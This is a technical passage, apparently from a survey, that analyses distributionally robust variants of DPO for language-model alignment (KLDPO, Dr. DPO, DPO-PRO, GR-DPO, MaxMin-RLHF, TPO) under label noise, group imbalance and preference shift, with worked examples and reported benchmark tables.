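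The two tilts also have opposite effects on a comparison where people disagree, with KLDPO moving the model's preference toward an even split and Dr. DPO moving it toward certainty. Suppose a response wins a share p of its recorded comparisons and the model can fit that preference separately from all others. Minimising the KLDPO objective with a fixed τ gives a learned preference whose log-odds are those of p multiplied by τ/(τ + 1). For Dr. DPO with β′ above 1, the multiplier is β′/(β′ − 1). With β′ at 1 or below, the probability the model gives to the majority response goes to 1.

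| Recorded preference | KLDPO, τ = 1 | DPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 74% | 63% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

Flipping 20% of the labels reduces a 90% preference to 74%. Dr. DPO with β′ = 2 raises it back to 89%, while KLDPO lowers it further. Dr. DPO comes close to the original 90% only because of the numbers chosen here, since it would also raise a 74% preference to 89% if no labels were wrong. At β′ = 1, minimising the Dr. DPO loss over the whole dataset is the same as maximising the average probability of the recorded labels. ROPO's bounded term has the same optimum.

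The ranking of the methods reverses when preferences actually shift. In an earlier example, a detailed answer won 76% of training comparisons but would win only 41% among the eventual users. KLDPO with τ = 1 would learn a preference of 64%, and its expected loss among those users would be 0.79, compared with 0.95 for DPO and 1.46 for Dr. DPO at β′ = 2. Its loss on the training distribution is slightly higher than DPO's, at 0.58 instead of 0.55. KLDPO still ranks the detailed answer first, which is wrong for most users, because worst-case training made the model less confident without providing information about which way preferences would change.

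Real datasets are likely to contain both mislabelled pairs and under-represented people. For a rough calculation, suppose that 15% of pairs are mislabelled and have a loss of 0.955 each, while the rest have a loss of 0.543. These losses are the late-training averages for suspect and clean pairs in Song and colleagues' audit. KLDPO would raise the mislabelled pairs' share of the total weight to 21% at τ = 1 and to 92% at τ = 0.1, while Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 would lower it to 10%. If those pairs were instead accurately labelled and came from people whom the dataset under-represents, each method's weights would stay the same, so Dr. DPO would down-weight the people whom KLDPO protects.

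One compromise is to discard the pairs with the most extreme losses and apply DRO to the rest. This would stop a few flipped labels from dominating the worst case, but it would remove accurate labels from people whose preferences the model has learned least well. Both tilts depend only on the loss, so choosing between them requires outside evidence about why the loss is high.

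## Robustness to labels, prompts and groups separately

An ambiguity set around the whole data distribution has a single radius, which limits the size of a shift but not its kind. In the example with four pairs, KLDPO's setting of τ = 1 corresponded to a radius of 0.38. That is enough to raise the share of editing requests from 2% to 23%, or to lower every 90% preference to 56%. A developer who worries only about unreliable labels therefore also trains the model to withstand a more than tenfold rise in editing requests, and the model loses some performance on ordinary data as a result.

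Kim and colleagues restrict the adversary to labels. They argue that developers choose the prompts and generate the responses, so collecting more data should reduce the uncertainty about both. More data won't remove the uncertainty about what people prefer, because judges make mistakes, disagree and change their minds. The argument is weaker for prompts than for responses, since data from current users reveals little about what future users will ask.

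KLDPO moves weight between pairs, so one mislabelled pair can take most of the weight. An adversary restricted to labels keeps each pair's total weight fixed and changes only how it is split between the two possible labels.

### A worst case for each label

DPO-PRO, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, starts from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. Let m be the implicit margin of the first response over the second. If the true probability is p, the expected loss on the pair is

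pφ(m) + (1 − p)φ(−m) = φ(m) + (1 − p)m

The adversary may choose any p between 0 and 1 that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q)

This limit, a chi-squared distance, is widest at q = 0.5 and shrinks to nothing as q approaches 0 or 1. Because the loss is linear in p, the worst value lies at one end of the permitted range. If the model favours the first response, the loss rises as p falls, and if it favours the second, the loss rises with p:

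worst p = max{0, q − √(ρq(1 − q))} if m > 0

worst p = min{1, q + √(ρq(1 − q))} if m < 0

Training puts this value into the loss and takes an ordinary gradient step. Unlike the practical versions of KLDPO and WDPO, the method solves its worst-case problem exactly, and it adds almost no computation.

With q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the square root is 0.145, so the worst-case probability is 0.555. DPO trained on the estimate itself has its lowest loss at a margin of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, while DPO-PRO's target margin is log(0.555/0.445) = 0.22.

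With q = 0.6, the worst case is 0.445 when the model favours the first response and 0.755 when it favours the second. A move away from zero in either direction raises the loss, so the target margin is 0. The same happens whenever

|q − ½| ≤ ½√(ρ/(1 + ρ))

At ρ = 0.1, this covers every preference between 35% and 65%.

| Estimated preference q | Target margin, DPO | Target margin, DPO-PRO (ρ = 0.1) |
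|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.14 |

KLDPO also pulls preferences towards an even split, but it never removes them entirely. DPO-PRO ignores weak preferences and keeps most of the strong ones. Ignoring weak preferences is reasonable for near-ties, where the direction of the preference is in doubt, but harder to defend when 60% of people consistently want one kind of answer and 40% consistently want the other. DPO-PRO treats both cases the same way because q is the same.

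DPO-PRO needs a probability q for each pair, but most datasets contain only a recorded choice. In that case q is 0 or 1, so the permitted range has no width and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO. To estimate q, Kim and colleagues suggest averaging several annotators' votes, querying a language-model judge repeatedly, or converting a reward-model margin into a probability.

Small panels of annotators produce extreme results. With three votes and ρ = 0.1, a 2–1 decision has a target margin of 0.07 and is almost ignored, while a unanimous decision gets no correction. A confident but mistaken reward model causes a similar problem. If it gives the worse response a 99% chance of winning, the adversary can lower this only to 96%, so the method protects least against the most confident errors.

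### How DPO-PRO performed

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. They took the true preference probabilities q* from a reward model and mixed in a share α of reversed preferences:

q = (1 − α)q* + α(1 − q*)

The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which a trained model's answer beat the dataset's chosen response. A reward model judged the answers for the first three columns, and GPT-4o-mini judged them for the last three.

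| Method | Reward model, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

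At α = 0.3, Dr. DPO came first and DPO second with both judges, ahead of all three versions of DPO-PRO, although the paper's summary states that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level on the reward-model measures. In an appendix, the formula for the Dr. DPO baseline has a positive exponent, which is KLDPO's tilt. If the code followed that formula, the row labelled Dr. DPO shows results for a method with the opposite tilt.

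DPO-PRO's clearest advantage is at α = 0.6, which the paper calls high noise. Flipping 60% of labels makes the data favour the wrong response. For example, a true preference of 90% becomes 42%. A developer in that position should reverse every label. All the training probabilities lie between 40% and 60%, so at ρ = 0.1 the target margin for every pair is zero. DPO-PRO does better here because it learns less from the misleading data.

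The second test used a public health task. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, runs a phone service for mothers and can make a limited number of live calls each week. Given an instruction such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries", a language model writes a short reward function that determines who gets the calls. GPT-4o-mini compared the simulated results of pairs of functions, ten times per pair, and the votes gave q. Kim and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with ρ = 0.1 and measured how often its functions beat those in the training data.

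| Method | No added flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| DPO-PRO | 35.3 | 63.9 |

DPO-PRO scored almost 20 points below DPO without added label flips and almost 19 points above it with them. But better handling of errors can't explain why DPO-PRO's own score nearly doubled when the labels got worse. At 30% flips, no estimated preference can exceed 70%, so no target margin can exceed 0.22 and the method has little to learn from. The dataset has only 190 instructions, which leaves few for testing, so chance may account for much of the reversal.

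### Letting the adversary flip a share of each label

A label-level worst case is also possible with ordinary yes-or-no labels. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, allow the adversary to flip up to a share ρ of each recorded label. If it flips a share ε, the loss on the pair is

(1 − ε)φ(m) + εφ(−m) = φ(m) + εm

When m is positive, flipping raises the loss and the adversary uses its whole allowance. When m is negative, flipping would lower the loss, so it leaves the label alone. The worst-case loss is therefore

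φ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0)

For every positive margin, the worst-case loss is exactly the conservative DPO (label smoothing) loss with a flip rate of ρ. Both have the same target margin for ρ below one half, log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.9 at ρ = 0.05. They differ only on pairs that the model ranks against the label. At a margin of −2 and ρ = 0.2, conservative DPO reduces the gradient weight from 0.88 to 0.68, while the worst-case loss leaves it at 0.88. A flipped pair that the model has learned to contradict therefore gets a larger gradient weight under the worst-case loss than under label smoothing.

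DPO-PRO becomes Jian and Yang's method when its labels are smoothed in advance. If each recorded label counts as a 95% preference and ρ = 0.1, the worst-case preference probability is 88.1% for a positive margin and 100% for a negative one. The loss is then φ(m) + 0.119 · max(m, 0), which is Jian and Yang's loss with a radius of 0.119.

The identity gives label smoothing a different justification. A method that corrects for random flips already in the data should enlarge margins, as rDPO does. A worst-case method shrinks them to guard against the possibility that preferences in deployment will be weaker than the recorded ones.

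Training with either label-level set cannot reverse the model's preference. In the earlier example, 76% of training labels favour the detailed answer but only 41% of eventual users do. DPO-PRO needs a radius of about 0.67 to include that change, and its target margin is then zero. Its loss among those users would be 0.69, compared with 0.95 for DPO, but the model would favour neither answer even though most of those users prefer the other one to the detailed one.

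### Training for the worst-off group

If the developer knows which group each label came from, the adversary can be limited to changing the groups' proportions. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g is the average DPO loss on group g's pairs. Equivalently, the adversary chooses group weights α_g that add up to one to maximise Σ α_g L_g(θ). The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups and has no radius, so the adversary can put all the weight on one group. The preferences within each group stay fixed. The paper calls the approach GRPO, and GR-DPO when it uses the DPO loss, though GRPO now usually means group relative policy optimisation.

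Finding the exact worst case at every step would require the loss on the whole dataset, so the algorithm adjusts the weights gradually. It draws a random pair, which comes from group g with probability N_g/N, and computes the pair's loss. It then multiplies that group's weight:

α_g ← α_g · exp(η · (N/N_g) · loss)

Next it rescales the weights to sum to one and takes a gradient step on the pair, weighted by α_g · N/N_g. The factor N/N_g compensates for small groups coming up less often.

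Because the updates multiply, a group's weight depends on its accumulated loss. If two groups keep average losses of 0.4 and 0.7 and η is 0.01, the second has about 1.35 times the weight of the first after 100 steps and 4.5 times after 500. The shift continues until the losses are equal or nearly all the weight is on the worse group. For convex losses, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√T over T steps. This result covers the case where only a model's last layer is trained.

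The first test of GR-DPO used simulated data with 300 comparisons and two groups. When one group was four times the size of the other but equally hard to learn, weighting groups by the inverse of their size worked nearly as well as GR-DPO. GR-DPO had a clearer advantage when the groups differed in difficulty, which size-based weights ignore.

For the test with real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They took 309 to 712 questions for each of Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The chosen response was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected response was another answer picked at random. They trained Gemma-2B with a variant called GR-IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a fixed target for every pair. Averaged over five runs, GR-IPO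 had a lower worst-country loss, a higher worst-country accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst countries than ordinary IPO. They report these results only in graphs, without giving numbers for the gains.

The weight moved to groups 2 and 5. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan has the most data of the five. Weighting by inverse size would then have reduced Japan's influence. The starting model already did worse on these two groups, so the problem was difficulty rather than a shortage of examples.

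This experiment measures how well a model predicts each country's most common answer. It can't show whether the method protects minorities within a country, because an answer chosen by 45% of Egyptians produces the same label as one chosen by 95%. The model also doesn't have to compromise between countries, since every prompt specifies which country's answer to predict.

### What the average user pays

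Naming the group in the prompt makes a large difference. Suppose again that group A prefers the detailed answer 90% of the time, group B prefers it 20% of the time, and A supplies 80% of the labels. The table shows the lowest-loss solution under several training rules, assuming the model can fit this comparison separately from all others.

| Training rule | Learned preference | Loss, A | Loss, B | Average over training data |
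|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76% | 0.39 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| 80% average loss, 20% worst group | 65% | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Worst group only | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DPO with the group in the prompt | 90% for A, 20% for B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

If the model doesn't know the user's group, training for the worst-off group leaves it indifferent. Group B's loss falls from 1.20 to 0.69, while group A's rises from 0.39 to 0.69. The second row uses a compromise that Ramesh and colleagues also propose:

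(1 − χ) · average loss + χ · worst-group loss

With χ = 0.2, group B gets more than half of the improvement and the average loss rises by only 0.03. The paper leaves the choice of χ open, and that choice depends partly on how much one group should give up for another.

If the prompt names the user's group, one model can serve every group, and ordinary DPO already finds the best solution for each. Worst-group weighting then matters only because training is imperfect. Groups share parameters, some have little data, and some are harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues therefore expect no significant advantage from it when the groups have similar amounts of data and are similarly hard to learn. Naming the group also requires the developer to know or guess each user's group in deployment, and even then, people in the same demographic group often disagree.

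### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst-group principle to reward-based training. They fit a separate reward function r_u to each group u, then train one policy to maximise the lowest score:

max over π of min over u of [average of r_u(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)]

The motivation is a lower bound on the error of a single reward model. A model trained on pooled labels learns a weighted average of the groups' preferences, where each group's weight is its share of the data, η_u. If rewards are linear, the distance between the pooled parameters and group u's own is at least proportional to ε(1 − η_u), where ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's. For the same ε, the bound for a group that supplies 20% of the data is four times the bound for one that supplies 80%. Chakraborty and colleagues call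 this an impossibility result, but it applies to a reward model that has no input identifying whose preference it is predicting.

In one experiment with film reviews, the majority wants positive reviews and doesn't care about length, while the minority wants short reviews and doesn't care about sentiment. A model trained on a single reward pooled from both groups wrote very positive reviews but ignored brevity. These preferences don't conflict, since a short positive review would satisfy everyone, so protecting the minority need not make the majority much worse off. It is harder when two groups want opposite answers.

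Comparing rewards between groups raises the same problem as comparing them between prompts, since adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group appears to be worst off. GR-DPO avoids this by comparing losses, which don't depend on such constants. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another solution, MinMax-DPO, which minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it would get under its own best policy minus the reward it actually gets, so any constant cancels.

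The practical difficulties are greater than with GR-DPO. *MPO* (2025) lists the need to train several reward models, the computational demands of reinforcement learning, and instability from balancing competing objectives.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

MaxMin-RLHF infers the groups by expectation-maximisation, so it doesn't need group labels. The procedure starts with several reward models, estimates which model best explains each choice, refits each model to the choices assigned to it, and repeats. EM-DPO does the same with policies instead of reward models, and MinMax-DPO uses the resulting groups.

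Annotator types are hard to recover because a single choice reveals very little about the person who made it. When two equal groups of annotators have opposite tastes, as in the earlier example, their pooled labels look exactly like coin tosses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that EM-DPO lacks guarantees and that recovering the types requires further assumptions.

Knowing which labels came from the same person, even an anonymous one, makes it much easier to distinguish random labels from consistent differences in preference. Suppose each annotator compares a detailed answer with a brief one on two different prompts. If every label were a coin toss, an annotator's two choices would match half the time. If each annotator prefers the detailed answer either 90% or 10% of the time, the choices match 82% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. *Direct Alignment with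 Heterogeneous Preferences* uses such links to improve DPO. Where these links are missing, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests richer feedback, such as judgements involving three options.

Other methods infer groups that have nothing to do with who the annotators are. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, work with the responses that a model generates during reinforcement learning. They add a small classifier to the network that estimates future rewards, and train it to split the responses into two groups whose average returns differ as much as possible. The policy then maximises

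average return − β_policy · variance of the groups' returns

The two parts alternate, so the groups change as the policy improves. On harder data, the method also relaxes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Zheng and colleagues report better results than ordinary PPO on general assistant tasks and summarisation.

Their groups separate easy cases from difficult ones. With two groups, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between their returns, and the policy can reduce this variance by improving on the difficult group or by getting worse on the easy one. Only the first term of the objective discourages getting worse on the easy group. A prompt may also be placed in the difficult group because the reward model gives every answer to it a low score, however good the answers are.

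Clustering texts by content is simpler still. In one experiment, Jian and Yang use K-means to sort prompts and responses into six clusters. This probably separates topics or writing styles, and it may protect rare topics. But people with opposite tastes often judge the same texts, so content alone is a poor guide to whose preferences a label records.

### When a group's loss is high because its labels are noisy

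A group can have a high loss because the model underfits it or because its labels contain more errors. Worst-group training gives the group more weight in both cases.

Suppose two equally large groups both prefer a response 90% of the time, but careless annotation flips 20% of the second group's labels, which lowers its recorded preference to 74%. DPO on the pooled data learns 82%. Worst-group training learns 74%, because even at the value that best fits the noisy group, that group's loss of 0.57 is higher than the clean group's 0.41. The clean group therefore has no influence on the result, and the model is further from both groups' true preference of 90% than if training had ignored the groups.

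In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) produced this failure in a simple classification task. They trained a linear classifier on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, and flipped 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. Worst-group training used only the noisy group and had a highest group loss of 0.35 on test data. Their alternative, which favours the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss over all groups, lowered this to 0.25. They found the same pattern with a larger network that classified images of digits.

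That alternative works because training on random errors does not help the model fit the other groups' preferences. But it would also give little weight to a group with unusual but accurate preferences, because training on that group's labels raises the loss of groups that want the opposite. This may be the group that a developer most wanted to protect.

Comparing groups by excess loss, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss the model class can reach on that group, handles the two cases better. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out that absolute losses are comparable only if this lowest loss is the same for every group, so it minimises the largest excess loss instead.

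In the example with careless annotators, the lowest achievable losses are 0.33 and 0.57. Equalising the groups' excess over these losses gives a learned preference of 82%, and the noisy group no longer dominates. In the example with opposed preferences, the method gives 56%, so group B still has far more influence than in DPO. The method therefore removes the advantage of random noise without ignoring real disagreement. However, it requires an estimate of each group's lowest loss, usually from a model trained on that group alone. For a small group, this model can overfit, making the estimate too low and exaggerating the group's excess. The method also doesn't correct errors that consistently favour the wrong response, since a model can learn them as easily as real preferences.

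Limiting how far the group weights may move is a cruder protection. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao (2026) includes an optional penalty for weights that differ from uniform, and proves that an efficient algorithm can handle arbitrary label errors and worst-case group weights together. The algorithm is guaranteed a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, but only for a single neuron with squared loss, which is a much simpler setting than training a language model.

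### Three adversaries in one training loop

TPO combines robustness to labels, prompts and groups, and gives each its own radius. It holds the responses fixed, because a preference dataset contains only the responses that annotators compared. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of pairs from every group.
2. For each pair, move the prompt's embeddings a short distance in the direction that most increases φ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0), the label-level loss.
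3. Average the resulting losses within each group, and multiply each group's weight by the exponential of its average loss times a step size.
4. If the weights have moved too far from the training proportions, bring them back to the nearest permitted values.
5. Update the language model on the weighted losses, with the moved embeddings and the group weights held fixed.

The limit in step 4 is a total variation distance. In the example with groups A and B, a radius of 0.2 would let the adversary raise B's share from 20% to 40%, which would lower the learned preference from 76% to 62%. GR-DPO's adversary has no such limit and would lower the learned preference to 50%.

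Step 2 is a narrower version of WDPO, which lets the adversary move the embeddings of responses as well as prompts. In theory, TPO finds the worst movement δ by maximising the loss minus (γ/2)‖δ‖², within a distance of √(2ρ_prompt). But in the out-of-distribution experiments, Jian and Yang take a single step from δ = 0, with a step size of 0.001. The penalty has no slope at zero, so γ doesn't affect that step. The distance limit matters only if the gradient's norm is very large, above about 14 at the smallest radius they tried and 141 at the largest. That would fit their finding that accuracy improved as the radius rose from very small values and then levelled off.

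To a first approximation, a single prompt step has the same effect on training as adding half the step size times the squared length of the gradient to the loss. This is WDPO's penalty, restricted to prompts, with a coefficient of 0.0005. TPO avoids WDPO's second differentiation by running the model again on the altered prompt, but the step still accounts for most of the training time that TPO adds to DPO. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on two H100 processors, group weighting added 3.5 minutes, the prompt step about ten, and the label penalty about one.

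Separate radii let a developer turn off protection that isn't needed. But the three adversaries don't share a budget, so the model trains against the worst labels, the worst prompts and the worst group proportions at the same time. Real changes in users may affect all three, though rarely each in the most harmful way. Three modest radii can therefore make the method too cautious, a criticism also made of sets around the whole distribution. Jian and Yang found that the label radius had the most influence, and that moderate values helped while large ones reduced accuracy.

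Their convergence guarantee depends on the smallest group. The bound on parameter error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), as in the published analysis of WDPO, but n is now the number of pairs in that group. If the group holds 3% of the data, n^(−1/4) is 2.4 times as large as it would be for the whole dataset. Dividing the data into finer groups protects more kinds of user in principle, but it weakens the guarantee.

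The levels also interact when one group has noisy labels. In TPO, a developer can treat those labels as less reliable by giving the group a larger label radius, but this can also increase their influence on the model, up to the limit set by the group radius. The label penalty adds ρ · max(m, 0) to the group's loss, and step 3 converts a higher loss into a higher weight. For example, with every margin at 1, raising the label radius from 0 to 0.2 increases the loss from 0.31 to 0.51.

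## What happens when deployment differs from the training data

Selection, reweighting and most forms of DRO change how much each preference pair counts, but not the pairs themselves. This limits how much they can help with prompts, people and responses that the dataset represents badly or not at all.

### Prompts and responses missing from the data

Reweighting can't help with a kind of request that has no pairs in the dataset. It can help with rare requests, but it can't add information about them. Suppose 20 of 10,000 pairs are about legal letters, and these requests will make up 10% of deployment. Reweighting to match that share gives each of the 20 pairs 50 times its original weight. The model still learns about legal letters from only 20 comparisons, and if 15% of labels are wrong, about three of those comparisons are mislabeled and get the same extra weight. The average loss over the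 whole dataset also becomes roughly as noisy as an average over 1,700 equally weighted pairs. The error bounds for KLDPO, WDPO and TPO don't remove this limit, because they assume good coverage under every distribution in the ambiguity set.

Wasserstein sets differ in principle because they include examples that are not in the dataset. In practice, WDPO and TPO approximate these examples by moving token embeddings a short distance. The new point usually lies between the vectors of real tokens, so it doesn't correspond to any actual text. Training also assumes that the label stays correct after the move. Replacing "happy" with "glad" in a prompt rarely changes which answer is better, but a change from "before" to "after" can reverse the preference, even if the two words have similar embeddings.

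Jian and Yang acknowledge that their perturbations may miss some kinds of variation in prompts, and suggest trying word substitutions or paraphrases instead. These would produce real text, but they would not turn a cooking question into a legal one. TPO also keeps every response fixed, so it can't show the model a new kind of answer.

### One set of labels, three explanations

A high loss shows that the model and the label disagree, but not why. Suppose 1,000 people each compare two answers once, and 800 of them choose answer A. At least three situations could produce these labels:

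- Everyone prefers A, but each person has a 20% chance of choosing B by mistake.
- A settled minority of 20% prefers B, and nobody makes mistakes.
- The two answers are so close that each person would choose A on 80% of occasions.

No weighting rule can distinguish between these situations using only the labels, because the data are the same in each. The limit Luo and colleagues derived for detecting flips assumes the true margin is known, but here the margin is also uncertain.

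The table shows what three methods would learn from these labels if the model could fit this comparison separately from all others. The last three columns give the expected loss on accurate labels in deployment.

| Method | Learned preference for A | Everyone prefers A | 20% of users prefer B | 50% of users prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 67% | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 80% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
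| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 94% | 0.06 | 0.62 | 1.45 |

Dr. DPO does best if the labels for B are mistakes. DPO does best if those labels are accurate and the users resemble the annotators. It also gives the right answer if everyone's preferences waver. KLDPO does best if the minority grows to half of all users.

### Choosing a radius without knowing the target

A radius chosen without knowledge of the target can easily be too small. Suppose a group with distinctive preferences supplies 20% of the labels. A KL radius of 0.1 on the group proportions covers an increase in its share to just under 40%, but an increase to 70% requires a radius of 0.58.

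If the developer knows that the group will make up 70% of users, worst-case training is no longer necessary, because ordinary training with the group's weight raised to 70% targets the right population. DRO is more useful when the developer can roughly estimate the size of a change but not its direction, perhaps by comparing users' prompts from different years.

Tuning on held-out training data can select the wrong radius. In the DPO experiments by Mandal and colleagues, it would have selected a radius of 1.0, which gave the lowest accuracy on HHH Alignment. A developer could tune on datasets like HHH Alignment instead, but those datasets could then no longer serve as tests on unseen data.

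Average scores can also make a radius look better than it is. When Mandal and colleagues tested their PPO models on RewardBench, a radius of 0.1 raised accuracy on reasoning from 45.9% to 55.9%. The gain came from one subset, where accuracy rose from 14.1% to 38.3%, which is still worse than guessing. Accuracy fell on the other six reasoning subsets. These figures come from a single run.

Jian and Yang chose TPO's radii by average accuracy on validation pairs from the training distribution. Those pairs don't reflect the later shift, so this procedure favours radii that help even without a shift. A method tuned this way may still do well under shift, but the tuning is no evidence that its ambiguity set is the right size.

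### When reweighting changes nothing

Worst-case training can also produce nearly the same model as ordinary training. A method designed for distribution shift should produce a different classifier from the one that best fits the training data. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) argues that DRO with f-divergences, a family of distances that includes KL divergence and total variation, is too pessimistic to do this. It attributes the problem to the losses used in classification and to an ambiguity set that is too flexible.

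This can happen, for example, when the loss just counts misranked pairs. The adversary creates the worst case by moving weight from correctly ranked pairs to misranked ones. With a KL radius of 0.38, an ordinary error rate of 20% becomes 60%, and one of 30% becomes 72%. The worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error and rises with it, so the model with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. The DPO loss is not a simple count, and KLDPO learns weaker preferences than DPO. But if the model can fit each comparison separately, KLDPO still ranks every pair of responses in the same order as DPO.

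Restricting the adversary to known groups can change which model is best. Suppose group A supplies 80% of the pairs and group B supplies 20%. One model has error rates of 10% on A and 50% on B, for an average of 18%. A second has an error rate of 20% on both, so its average is 20%. Ordinary training favours the first model because its average error is lower, but worst-group training favours the second because its highest group error is 20% rather than 50%.

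A separate problem arises when a model is overparameterised, meaning it has more than enough capacity to fit its training data. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that repeatedly update a model while changing the weights on its training examples, including several forms of DRO. It shows that, for overparameterised models, these methods end close to the result of ordinary training. Adding a little regularisation doesn't help if it barely affects accuracy on the training data.

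The reason is easiest to see in a linear model with a squared loss, more parameters than examples, and linearly independent inputs. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever the example weights are. Only one combination fits every example exactly, so all positive weights lead to the same final model. The weights affect only how quickly the model fits each example.

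This theory probably doesn't describe the DPO experiments with larger models, because these usually stop after a few passes through the data. The model in Song and colleagues' audit, for example, was far from fitting every pair even late in training, so different weights could have changed the result. Small models trained for longer may come closer to the theory's conditions. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 40 passes in their emotion experiment, and KLDPO still behaved differently from DPO. WDPO did too, but it penalises sensitivity to the input instead of reweighting pairs, so the argument about weights doesn't apply to it.

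Stopping early also leaves reweighting vulnerable to wrong labels. In *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that a few mislabelled examples with very large losses can dominate KL-based DRO, and they cite DORO, an earlier method that combines DRO with protection against outliers. In DPO, the danger from these examples grows as the model learns to contradict flipped labels. If training continued until the model had memorised those labels too, their losses would fall and the weights would become more equal again. DPO usually stops before that point, which is also why reweighting can still affect the model.

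### Responses that become more likely during training

Training itself causes some of the shift. Xu and colleagues distinguish changes in users' preferences from the mismatch between the trained model and the model that generated the responses in the data. This mismatch can arise even if the prompts and users stay the same.

Suppose the starting model gives the chosen response a probability of 20%, the rejected one 20%, and all other responses together 60%. Here are two models that could result from training:

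| Model | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | Implicit margin, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0 |
| Trained model 1 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.23 |
| Trained model 2 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.23 |

Both models have the same DPO loss on this pair, because both make the chosen response ten times as likely as the rejected one. But most of model 2's answers now come from outside the pair, and this comparison provides no information about their quality. Changing the pair's weight doesn't distinguish the two models either, and neither does any rule that sets weights from the implicit margin, because that margin depends only on the two recorded responses.

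Tests that only check whether the model prefers the better of two recorded responses also miss this problem, because they don't measure the quality of the responses it writes.

### TPO's simulated shifts

Jian and Yang compared robust methods on shifts they created using short English social media posts labelled by emotion. They trained a reward model to score text for five emotions and fine-tuned the base language models on the posts. A base model wrote eight completions for each prompt, which was the first four tokens of a post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring completions became the chosen and rejected responses. For the training pairs, they weighted fear at 0.8 and anger at 0.2 in the score.

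They then changed the test data in four ways:

- **Groups:** they divided the data into six clusters and changed their shares from 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% to equal proportions.
- **Prompts:** they replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym, choosing from a list of six words.
- **Preferences:** they changed the weights to 0.2 for fear and 0.8 for anger.
- **Combined:** they made all three changes at once.

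The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test data | DPO | WDPO | Dr. DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, no shift | 88.8 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, groups | 88.2 | 87.2 | 84.7 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, prompts | 87.8 | 87.8 | 83.7 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, preferences | 86.9 | 85.3 | 82.9 | 88.3 |
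| Llama-3.2-1B, combined | 87.4 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, no shift | 86.9 | 84.9 | 84.8 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, groups | 81.8 | 82.7 | 81.7 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, prompts | 83.2 | 85.1 | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, preferences | 82.9 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, combined | 82.6 | 84.2 | 81.3 | 85.3 |

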